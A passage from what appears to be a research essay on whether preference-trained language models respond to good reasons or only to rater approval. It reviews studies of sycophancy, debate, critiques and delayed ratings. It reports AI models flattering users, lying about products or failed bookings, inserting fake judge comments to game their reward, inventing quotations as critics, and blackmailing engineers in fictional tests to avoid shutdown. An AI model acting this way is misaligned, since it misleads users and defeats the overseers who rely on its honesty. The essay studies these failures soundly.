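Experiments with real people have tested a milder version of the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own past with either a sycophantic model or one set up not to be. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and somewhat less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The results followed the same pattern in a companion experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts.

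This is the clearest evidence against premise 4 from an experiment with real people. The answers changed what participants believed about the disputed question, and participants then rated those answers. But the ratings might have been higher because people like being agreed with, whether or not the answers changed their minds. Separating the two explanations would require ratings from people whose beliefs the answers did not change.

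People who choose a sycophantic model don't seem to do so because they find its advice more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two systems, so a model that could tell these people apart could win more approval by treating them differently.

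More sycophancy doesn't always win more approval, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of the same model, each with different instructions, on about 400 people. Half discussed policy questions and half got feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

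Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so a small advantage for flattery could have gone undetected. The participants also weren't rating the factual answers from the accuracy test, so they may have rated the accurate version lower more because of its manner than because they disliked the truth. Still, if ordinary models are already about as agreeable as users want, training on users' ratings would discourage frankness without rewarding more flattery.

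The largest body of evidence comes from ratings that users gave outside any experiment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Users gave these interactions a higher share of thumbs up than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

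Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, and well below average where they had acted on its advice or value judgements and often regretted it. No one knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. But we would expect this pattern if premise 4 fails, because a user who has come to believe something false has no reason to mark down the conversation that convinced them.

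### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will favor sycophancy more when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Someone who expresses a belief in a prompt may want to hear it confirmed, while an independent rater may not share the belief and gains nothing from the flattery. A good test would have both the prompt's author and several strangers rate the same pairs of answers, but no one seems to have published one.

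Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets is the nearest substitute, and it gives the conjecture mixed support. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was by far the strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions. But the researchers also calculated how often raters preferred an answer that agreed inappropriately over one that didn't, minus how often they preferred the reverse. This difference was 2.0 percentage points for Chatbot Arena, 2.3 for HH-RLHF and close to zero for Community Alignment.

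HH-RLHF is an awkward comparison, however, because its crowdworkers were paid to play the user and may not have held the beliefs they expressed. Chatbot Arena also contains more invalid claims than HH-RLHF.

People may also differ in how they judge answers to their own questions. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but sounded open to correction, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, while HH-RLHF raters preferred the more agreeable one in such cases by 6.7 points. So people who want to know whether they are wrong may judge answers to their own questions better than a stranger would. The conjecture may then hold only for people who don't want to know.

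### What independent raters can and can't fix

A defender of the inheritance argument can reply that all this is a problem only when users are the raters, and that the argument still holds for independent annotators. Williams and colleagues accept part of this. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses and has to rely on whatever works across the whole pool. In the example with 2% gameable users, assigning the same people at random to rate each other's conversations would produce the harmless result, because the other raters would outvote the gameable ones everywhere.

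Some evidence for this comes from a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite the behaviour that users had rated highly. Selection neither substantially increased that behaviour nor reduced it, so the preference model didn't favour it as strongly as users' raw ratings would suggest.

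Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters. Variety helps most if raters judge other people's conversations, because when they judge their own, a more varied pool just gives the model more groups to tailor its answers to. Averages over a varied pool can also hide problems. Raters in Community Alignment show almost no overall preference for agreement, yet when responses addressed invalid factual claims, US raters preferred the more agreeable one by 10.1 points, although this figure comes from only 375 comparisons.

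Collecting ratings later should help when users discover a mistake in the meantime. Some Claude users regretted sending messages the model had drafted for them almost as soon as they sent them, and a rating collected a day later would probably reflect that. But most users who had acted on false beliefs still expressed those beliefs and no regret. Asking them again later would help only if something had corrected the belief, which is a reason to collect feedback once outcomes are known.

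None of these measures removes influence that works on most people, including independent evaluators like those Wen and colleagues used. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may also share a bias caused by those conditions.

Users have some influence over which models a developer keeps, even when other people rate the training data. A developer who trains only on independent ratings may still choose between finished models by how many users come back, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

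## What changes when raters get help or their reasons enter training

If rater competence determines how well a model tracks reasons, more competent raters should produce a model that tracks them better. Developers can make their existing raters more competent by showing them the case against an answer, or by waiting to ask for a rating until the raters know how the advice turned out. Chandna and colleagues made this kind of change in their corrected run, and accuracy rose once the reward model had the full information.

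Most studies of giving raters help measure only how often the raters reach the right verdict. Far fewer train a model with the improved raters. Better raters don't guarantee a better model, because training can still reward the model for exploiting the mistakes they make.

### One adviser or two opponents

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their raters. Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is rewarded for exposing it.

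In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how well judges do in such debates. The judges answered reading questions from QuALITY without seeing the stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Other judges heard from a single adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how often judges chose correctly between two answers.

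| Help for the judge | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opponents | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to like best. This made language-model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard two opponents debate, because selection helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent. Optimising arguments for persuasiveness can therefore help raters who hear both sides.

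The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, though. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's advantage comes from experiments where the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. On many questions, chatbots are right more than half the time. A judge who always believed an adviser that was right nine times in ten would score 90%, slightly better than the people who judged debates.

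Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. So the debates gave judges evidence as well as an opposing argument.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates in which neither side had a text that the judge couldn't see. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the share went from 51.3% to 48.8% when participants heard from a single adviser.

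With about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two claims. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve. The study is decent evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate makes them reliable raters. Weighted voting among several judges did somewhat better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

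In the same study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### A single critique

A cheaper form of help is to have one model criticise another's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their own answers are also harder to criticise.

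Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answer and could see all the relevant information. They also removed the unfairness in Khan and colleagues' comparison by having the adviser defend an answer it had produced itself and letting the critic agree.

Adding a critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right answers would be, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

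In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the limit as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

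The same is probably true of a lay rater judging advice on aspirin. A critique that mentions the risk of bleeding helps if the rater looks up the guidance, but a rater who goes by tone would just be choosing between two confident texts.

### Models trained with better-informed judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early success for debate as a training method. Its main result, however, was about the judge's accuracy, while developers usually want a model that gives good answers without an opponent.

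In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. The researchers generated many answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected among them using the approval of a weaker model, the judge. On ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. When the judge could read a critique of each answer, selection improved accuracy. Selecting for the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. On a set of abstract puzzles, however, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without critiques. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

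Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge didn't know the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution didn't win.

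Without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

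The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Giving the first model a chance to reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

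Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, the usual format in preference training. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than it did a judge that saw a single solution, because the side-by-side judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

A judge can also get worse while the trained model gets better. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic was winning with spurious objections. This can happen because optimisation depends mainly on which answers score higher, and a judge that wrongly rejects many good solutions can still reject bad ones more often.

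These results support the inheritance argument more directly than the studies of judges do. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as the judge in both versions of their main experiment, and giving the judge better access to reasons made the trained model more accurate. But the judge was assessing mathematics, where a valid objection can settle the matter. The researchers warn that it may be much harder for a judge to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value.

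### Expert raters and separate scores

Experts can make the usual comparisons in place of lay raters. If pharmacists rate advice on aspirin, the reward favours the right answer. Experts disagree more on questions without a settled answer, and in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested ways to get more consistent judgements from them. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for new studies. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

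Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% when counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people in different pairs, so it can't have risen just because partners persuaded each other. Some of the original disagreements came from misreadings, which a conversation can correct.

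Keeping only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% but left just 92 comparisons. Filtering like this makes the data cleaner but removes the close calls, so a reward model trained on the result would have to extrapolate to them. The study also didn't train a model on these preferences, so it shows how to get more consistent raters but not how they would affect the resulting models.

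Another approach is to ask raters for several scores instead of one verdict. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that supervision for AI-generated graphic design comes mostly from single overall verdicts, so their dataset, also called *TASTE*, records professional designers' preferences on several dimensions.

Scoring each quality separately gives a reward model information about why an answer won. Suppose a rater gives one answer 4 out of 5 for evidence and 2 for clarity, and another 2 for evidence and 5 for clarity. The second wins by 7 points to 6, but a single verdict would record only that it won. With separate scores, a developer who cares more about truth can count evidence twice, so the first answer wins by 10 to 9.

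The developer now has to choose the weights, and whoever writes the criteria can leave out something important. A rater who can't tell good evidence from bad will misjudge a score for evidence as easily as an overall verdict. The legal comparisons in *JudgmentBench* also showed that written criteria don't always improve on a simple choice between two answers.

### Ratings given after the outcome

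Someone who rates advice on the spot is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too hopeful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore had raters wait until they knew a simulated outcome, since real outcomes take time and bad ones hurt people.

The main setting was an online shop where a shopper needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, but the shopper had to ask for them. A language model played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and compared two versions of the service. In one training run it gave its preference right after the decision, and in the other only after learning more about what it had bought.

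The researchers scored each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered this score to below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features the products lacked. Training on delayed ratings raised both.

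Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the chatbots trained on immediate and delayed ratings about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is some of the best evidence that better-informed raters lead to a more truthful model, because the researchers trained the models and then measured their effects on real people. Some of the improvement also carried over to a separate set of tests for made-up claims, where the model trained on delayed ratings averaged 50%, compared with 44% for the original model and 43% for the one trained on immediate ratings.

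The method tolerates some errors in the simulation. These errors make the ratings less informative, but the chatbot's claims can't improve the product the simulator reports, so exaggerating no longer raises its ratings.

Delayed ratings work less well when outcomes are slow or ambiguous. Someone who takes aspirin for ten years without a heart attack can't know whether the aspirin prevented one. A simulator could supply the missing outcome only if it already reflected the current evidence. One built on the outdated advice would produce patients who stay healthy and are grateful for that advice. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing didn't learn anything new, so they couldn't give a chatbot a lower rating for talking them out of a suitable product.

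### AI raters

Kenton's and Liang's teams both used language models as raters during training. Kenton's team deliberately chose a weaker model to imitate a supervisor less capable than the model it oversees, while Liang's team used a model to stand in for human shoppers. How well this works depends on the rater model's competence. Baig and colleagues used their 92 comparisons to measure that competence on research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

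The sample is small, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, but Fable 5's mistakes seem to follow a pattern. It was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, and a rater that consistently applies the wrong standard can do worse than guessing.

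Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at carrying out tasks on general tests. That skill evidently doesn't ensure good judgement about which research is worth doing, at least by experts' standards. The benchmark treats the experts' preferences as correct, so it can't show whether a model ever disagreed with them for good reasons.

Averaging repeated verdicts from the same model doesn't remove the weaknesses they share. When Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts for every solution, the model trained without a critic still learned to exploit those weaknesses.

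### Training on explained principles

Critiques and delayed ratings improve the judgement behind a score, but the rater's reasons still don't enter the training data. Developers can also train a model on text that explains why it should behave in a certain way.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. An earlier version listed standalone principles. Anthropic now also explains its reasons, because it believes that to exercise good judgement in new situations, a model must understand why it should act in a certain way. Claude uses the document to write training material, including conversations in which the principles might matter and responses that follow them.

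Explanations are meant to give a model information that rewarded answers lack, such as when to hedge, which InstructGPT did needlessly about the pumpkin. An explanation can state, for example, that uncertain evidence calls for caution because people may act on the answer.

Approval still plays a part in this process, because Claude also uses the document to rank possible responses, and those rankings can go into training. The rater is then a model applying written principles, with whatever blind spots it has. The document also can't supply missing facts, so a principle about following the evidence won't correct the advice on aspirin unless the model has learned the current evidence elsewhere.

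It is less clear whether the explanations work as reasons or just as more text to match. Training on written explanations makes the model more likely to produce their words, as training on any other text would. To tell the difference, we need to check whether the trained model behaves differently when the reasons are different.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. About 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

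The result for advice is more informative. In that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives guidance, so the model can't have improved just by copying behaviour from similar scenes. It must have learned something more general, but that could be an aversion to anything that looks unethical, which would lower the blackmail rate without making the model sensitive to the reasons in a particular case.

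A stricter test would change the reasons and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could train one model on cautious answers and another on the same answers with explanations of why caution was right, then ask both about cases where the evidence is overwhelming. If the explanations work as reasons, the second model should drop its caution more readily in those cases.

Reading the model's explanations wouldn't be enough, since the model that recommended methamphetamine in Williams and colleagues' experiments wrote out its reasoning too.

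Later training can also override a stated principle. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded anything, because their reward was the same. Training on explanations may have a more lasting effect than an instruction in a prompt, but a developer who then trains the model for approval would have to check how much of that effect remains.

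## Whether the trained model is selected for good reasons or for approval

Suppose the raters know their subject, can see the evidence and have time to read it. Suppose also that the reward model copies their judgement faithfully, optimisation preserves it, and the finished model advises healthy 65-year-olds against starting aspirin and explains why. Premises 1 to 4 of the inheritance argument are then true, but a critic can still reject premise 5, which holds that sensitivity to reasons acquired this way counts against the charge of indifference. The critic argues that training rewarded the model for winning approval, and that the model became sensitive to good reasons only because these raters happened to insist on them.

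Similarly, philosophers of biology have long argued about how to tell whether a trait evolved because of one of its properties or because of another that usually accompanied it.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober drew the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" in 1984. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains it with Sober's example of a child's toy. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes in them, and the upper layer has the bigger holes. When someone puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones and shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and selection of small balls, because every ball at the bottom is both. But there has been selection for smallness only, because size got the balls through the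 holes and colour made no difference. A small blue ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would have stayed at the top.

The same test works well on the features of an answer. In an earlier example, competent raters always chose the better-supported answer, which was also the more assured one in 90 of every 100 comparisons. The other ten comparisons show that these raters were selecting for support. A reward model that scored only assurance would select for assurance. It would still usually pick the better-supported answer, but only because that answer is usually the more assured one, as with the colour of the balls.

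The critic now applies the test to approval. Training would have reinforced an unsupported answer if the raters had liked it, and would not have reinforced a well-supported answer they disliked. So it seems that training selects for approval even when the raters are pharmacists, and that it reinforces well-supported answers only because the raters like them.

The same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion in a parallel case that Artiga discusses from the philosophers Goode and Griffiths. Polar bear fur is both warm and heavy, and Sober's test correctly implies that evolution selected it for its warmth rather than its weight. But the test gives the wrong result if we compare warmth with fitness, meaning whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. Warm fur that didn't improve fitness would not have spread, while fur that improved fitness without being warm would have. The test would therefore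 imply that evolution selected the fur for fitness and not for warmth, even though the fur improved fitness by being warm.

Approval plays roughly the same role in preference training as fitness does in evolution. Training reinforces the answers that raters are predicted to approve of, whoever the raters are. Saying that it selects for approval therefore describes the procedure but doesn't specify what a particular group of raters approves of.

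### The frog and the fly

*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) describes the standard example in this debate, a leopard frog that shoots out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. In the frog's natural surroundings these things are often flies, but an airgun pellet can set off the same response. Philosophers disagree about whether the brain state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, food, or merely something small, dark and moving. All three help to explain why the mechanism evolved, because the frog tracks dark moving things to track flies, and tracks flies to get food.

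We can describe a model trained by pharmacists in the same way. It responds to patterns in text that usually go with good evidence, in order to give well-supported answers, in order to win approval. As with the frog, "in order to" means that each step helps explain why selection kept the one before it, and doesn't imply a plan.

Many philosophers have tried to use Sober's test to decide what the frog's brain state represents. Artiga objects that the test can only separate properties that had a causal role from those that didn't, and all the candidates for what the frog represents had one. The frog could not have detected flies if they had not been dark and moving, and catching them would have been useless if they had not been food. Changing the colour of the balls doesn't change the toy's result, but changing any of these facts about flies would probably have led frogs to die out or evolve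 a different mechanism. To choose between the candidates, philosophers have to imagine different frogs as well as different flies. Their answer then depends on things like whether the frog's other possible prey would have been poisonous or too fast to catch, which seems irrelevant to what real frogs represent.

Artiga's objection also applies to the critic's argument about the pharmacists. The evidence caused their approval, and their approval caused training to reinforce the answer. Since both were causes, Sober's distinction can't show that training selected for approval and that good support was a side effect, or the reverse. But it does distinguish the pharmacists from raters who go entirely by tone, because the evidence had no effect on those raters' approval.

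Bergman concludes that the question about the frog has no single right answer, and that this is not a defect in the theory, just as borderline cases are not a defect in the word "bald". If the same is true of models, the critic and the defender are each right about part of the explanation. That would help the defender, because premise 5 only requires that good reasons partly explain the answers.

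### The function of stating truths

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give an argument that would help the defender more. They ask whether a language model's words are about anything in the world, or mean something only because people interpret them. They think the words can be about the world only if they are subject to a standard that depends on how the world is, and that a function can supply one.

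This is the familiar kind of function, which comes from selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that something can have such a function and fail to perform it. For example, a defective pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Some philosophers hold that learning and conditioning can also give things functions, in which case training could give a model functions.

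Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next word a language model's proximate function, and argue that the model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting words. In preference training, developers tell raters to rank answers by explicit norms, usually including truthfulness. Since whether an answer is truthful depends on the facts, training rewards the model for matching the facts and penalises it for failing to. This gives the model the function of producing factually correct statements. When it says something false, it fails at this function and misrepresents the world.

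They don't claim that models understand what truth is or that they are usually accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm response still has the function of detecting predators.

The weak point in this argument is that raters told to reward truth can only reward what they believe to be true. A lay rater might follow the instruction conscientiously and still choose the answer that recommends aspirin. The instruction may also compete with others, as it did for InstructGPT, whose raters put helpfulness first during training. The argument is stronger for mathematics problems with checkable answers, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

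### The words raters would approve of

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. In his account, preference training changes the question slightly, to which of the words that users and raters would most approve of are likely to come next.

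Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom some people love and others hate. Before preference training, a model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or with a crude insult. If developers tell raters to favour political neutrality, the tuned model might say "a well-known politician" instead. That completion is true, but on Shanahan's account the model gives it because raters would approve.

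The two accounts fit equally well as long as raters approve of what is true. The table shows what we should expect when only one thing changes.

| What changes | If the model performs the function of stating truths | If it gives the words raters would most approve of |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, in a way raters would notice | The answer changes | The answer changes |
| The evidence, in a way raters would miss | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
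| The beliefs the user expresses | The factual claims stay the same | The claims shift towards the user's beliefs, if raters reward agreement |

Some sycophancy results fit the last column. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that telling models about the user made the models more likely, on average, to agree wrongly, and Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings. But nobody had told the booking assistant's simulated users to reward truthfulness, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't imply that the assistant had the function of stating truths.

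Failing these tests wouldn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, because a model can have a function it performs badly. But this also limits how much their conclusion supports premise 5. The charge of indifference is about what explains the answers a model actually gives, and a function it rarely performs explains few of them.

### A politician with good arguments

Someone who regularly gives good reasons may be indifferent to them and use them only because they work. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines Candidate Green, who runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts which policies are popular. She adopts those policies whether or not she supports them, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin adds that the popular policies may be objectively correct, in which case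 her voters hear good arguments for the right policies and vote for her on that basis. Nothing interferes with their reasoning, but Gorin still thinks she manipulates them, because she cares only about whether her arguments work.

Green's case is a serious problem for premise 5. Suppose the policies are popular because voters have correctly seen their merits. The explanation of Green's speeches then includes good reasons, just as the explanation of the pharmacist-trained model's advice does. If Green is still a manipulator, the presence of good reasons in the explanation isn't enough to rule out manipulation.

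Part of what seems wrong with Green is that she hides her real aim, which most of her voters oppose. A model trained on approval needn't have a hidden aim. If Green wanted only to hold office, and pursued that by arguing well for correct policies, many people would probably call her an opportunist rather than a manipulator. But the indifference view would still count her as a manipulator, and the inheritance argument is a reply to that view.

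Even perfect raters may not solve the problem. Suppose they see all the evidence, never get tired, and approve an answer only because it shows them good reasons. A model trained on their choices could be right every time. But Green would also give only good arguments to voters like these. She would still be indifferent, because she would argue for a bad policy if the polls favoured it.

Unlike Green, a finished model doesn't check the polls. If the pharmacists changed their minds tomorrow, the model would give the same advice until someone retrained it. In this respect, Green is more like the training process, and the model is like a speechwriter she hired because the speeches won votes. The speechwriter might care about the arguments or might just be good at pleasing crowds. If voters judged arguments perfectly, both kinds would write equally successful speeches, and Green would have no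 reason to prefer either.

Perfect raters therefore don't settle whether the model is selected for good reasons or for approval. In their training data, the answer that the evidence supports is always the one the audience will approve of, so a model could learn to aim at either. The frog would be in the same position in a pond where every small, dark, moving thing was a fly. The difference would appear only when the model met ordinary users, some of whom would approve of being told to take aspirin whether or not the evidence supported it.

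Another of Gorin's cases shows how little a good record can prove. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends those months winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. They then have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. All the advice was good, but Gorin thinks it plausible that you were being manipulated the whole time.

### Klenk's counterfactual test

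The wording of a message often doesn't show whether it is manipulative. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. Klenk therefore suggests, only as an initial idea, comparing a system's output with what it would have been if the aim were to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a possible sign of indifference to revealing them.

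In the aspirin example, an answer meant to reveal reasons would mention the risk of bleeding and the exception for people with heart disease. The model that lay people trained recommends aspirin, so it fails Klenk's test. A model that only outputs "No, don't take it" also fails, because it gives the user no reason. If pharmacists rewarded correct verdicts and ignored the explanations, they could train a model that is accurate but still fails the test.

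The test can also wrongly count a sincere but uninformed speaker as indifferent to reasons. A sincere doctor who hasn't seen the 2022 guidance might recommend aspirin, while a well-informed attempt to reveal reasons would produce different advice. A fair comparison would be with what the same doctor, with the same knowledge, would have said if they were trying to reveal reasons. With a language model, we could ask neutrally what the evidence on aspirin shows, and then ask again as a user who clearly hopes to be told to take it. If the model gets the first question right and the second wrong, ignorance doesn't explain the difference.

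Green presents the opposite problem because her speeches could match a sincere supporter's word for word. We would then find nothing wrong by comparing one speech from each. We would have to compare the two speakers across many audiences, including some who preferred bad policies.

Artiga's objection to imagining different frogs also applies here. The answer a model would have given with a different aim depends on how we imagine giving it that aim. We could change its instructions, its raters or its reward, and each change might produce a different answer for reasons that have little to do with why the real model answers as it does. Testing the same model in different situations avoids this problem because the model doesn't change.

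### How children learn to give reasons

Defenders of premise 5 can reply that people also learn to reason partly through approval. Parents praise a child for explaining what is wrong instead of shouting, and teachers give better marks to essays with better arguments. These adults have gaps in their knowledge and sometimes reward the wrong thing, yet we don't conclude that everyone brought up this way is indifferent to reasons. So we can't conclude that a model is indifferent to reasons just because approval shaped how it argues.

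This is a good reply to the critic, but it also weakens premise 5. If learning through approval doesn't show that someone is indifferent to good reasons, learning through the approval of competent people doesn't show that they respond to them, since careful, honest parents can raise a flatterer. Premise 5 relies on the model's origin, like the accusation it is meant to answer. The comparison with children suggests looking at how the model behaves now.

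History may still matter if a model's aims depend on its functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the theory in which recent selection determines a thing's function. On this version, penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, though their ancestors' forelimbs did. The function of a habit of giving reasons could also change. A child might start giving reasons to please adults and keep doing so because it helps the child find things out. Training on problems with checkable answers might cause a similar change in a model, because correct answers earn the reward whether or not anyone likes them. If training on users' ratings came last, it could have the opposite effect.

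Children also get corrections that don't come from their parents. Shanahan points out that people learn language in a community and a world they share with others, and can consult this world to settle disagreements. Someone who grew up believing that wet hair causes colds can find out that it doesn't. Preference training doesn't give a model this kind of correction if all its raters share the false belief.

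The difference is smaller than it looks, because people get much of their knowledge second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never had direct contact with enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it. They regard a language model as a further link in the same chain of testimony. Shanahan accepts that it is more compelling to describe a whole system as having beliefs if it regularly consults trustworthy sources. Many current models can search the web, which gives them access to better evidence than their raters had. But a model could find the current guidance on aspirin and still tell users what they hoped to hear.

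### Whether approval can teach a model to find the truth

A more ambitious reply is that working out what is true may be the most reliable way to win approval. If so, training that rewards only approval might still build a process that responds to good reasons.

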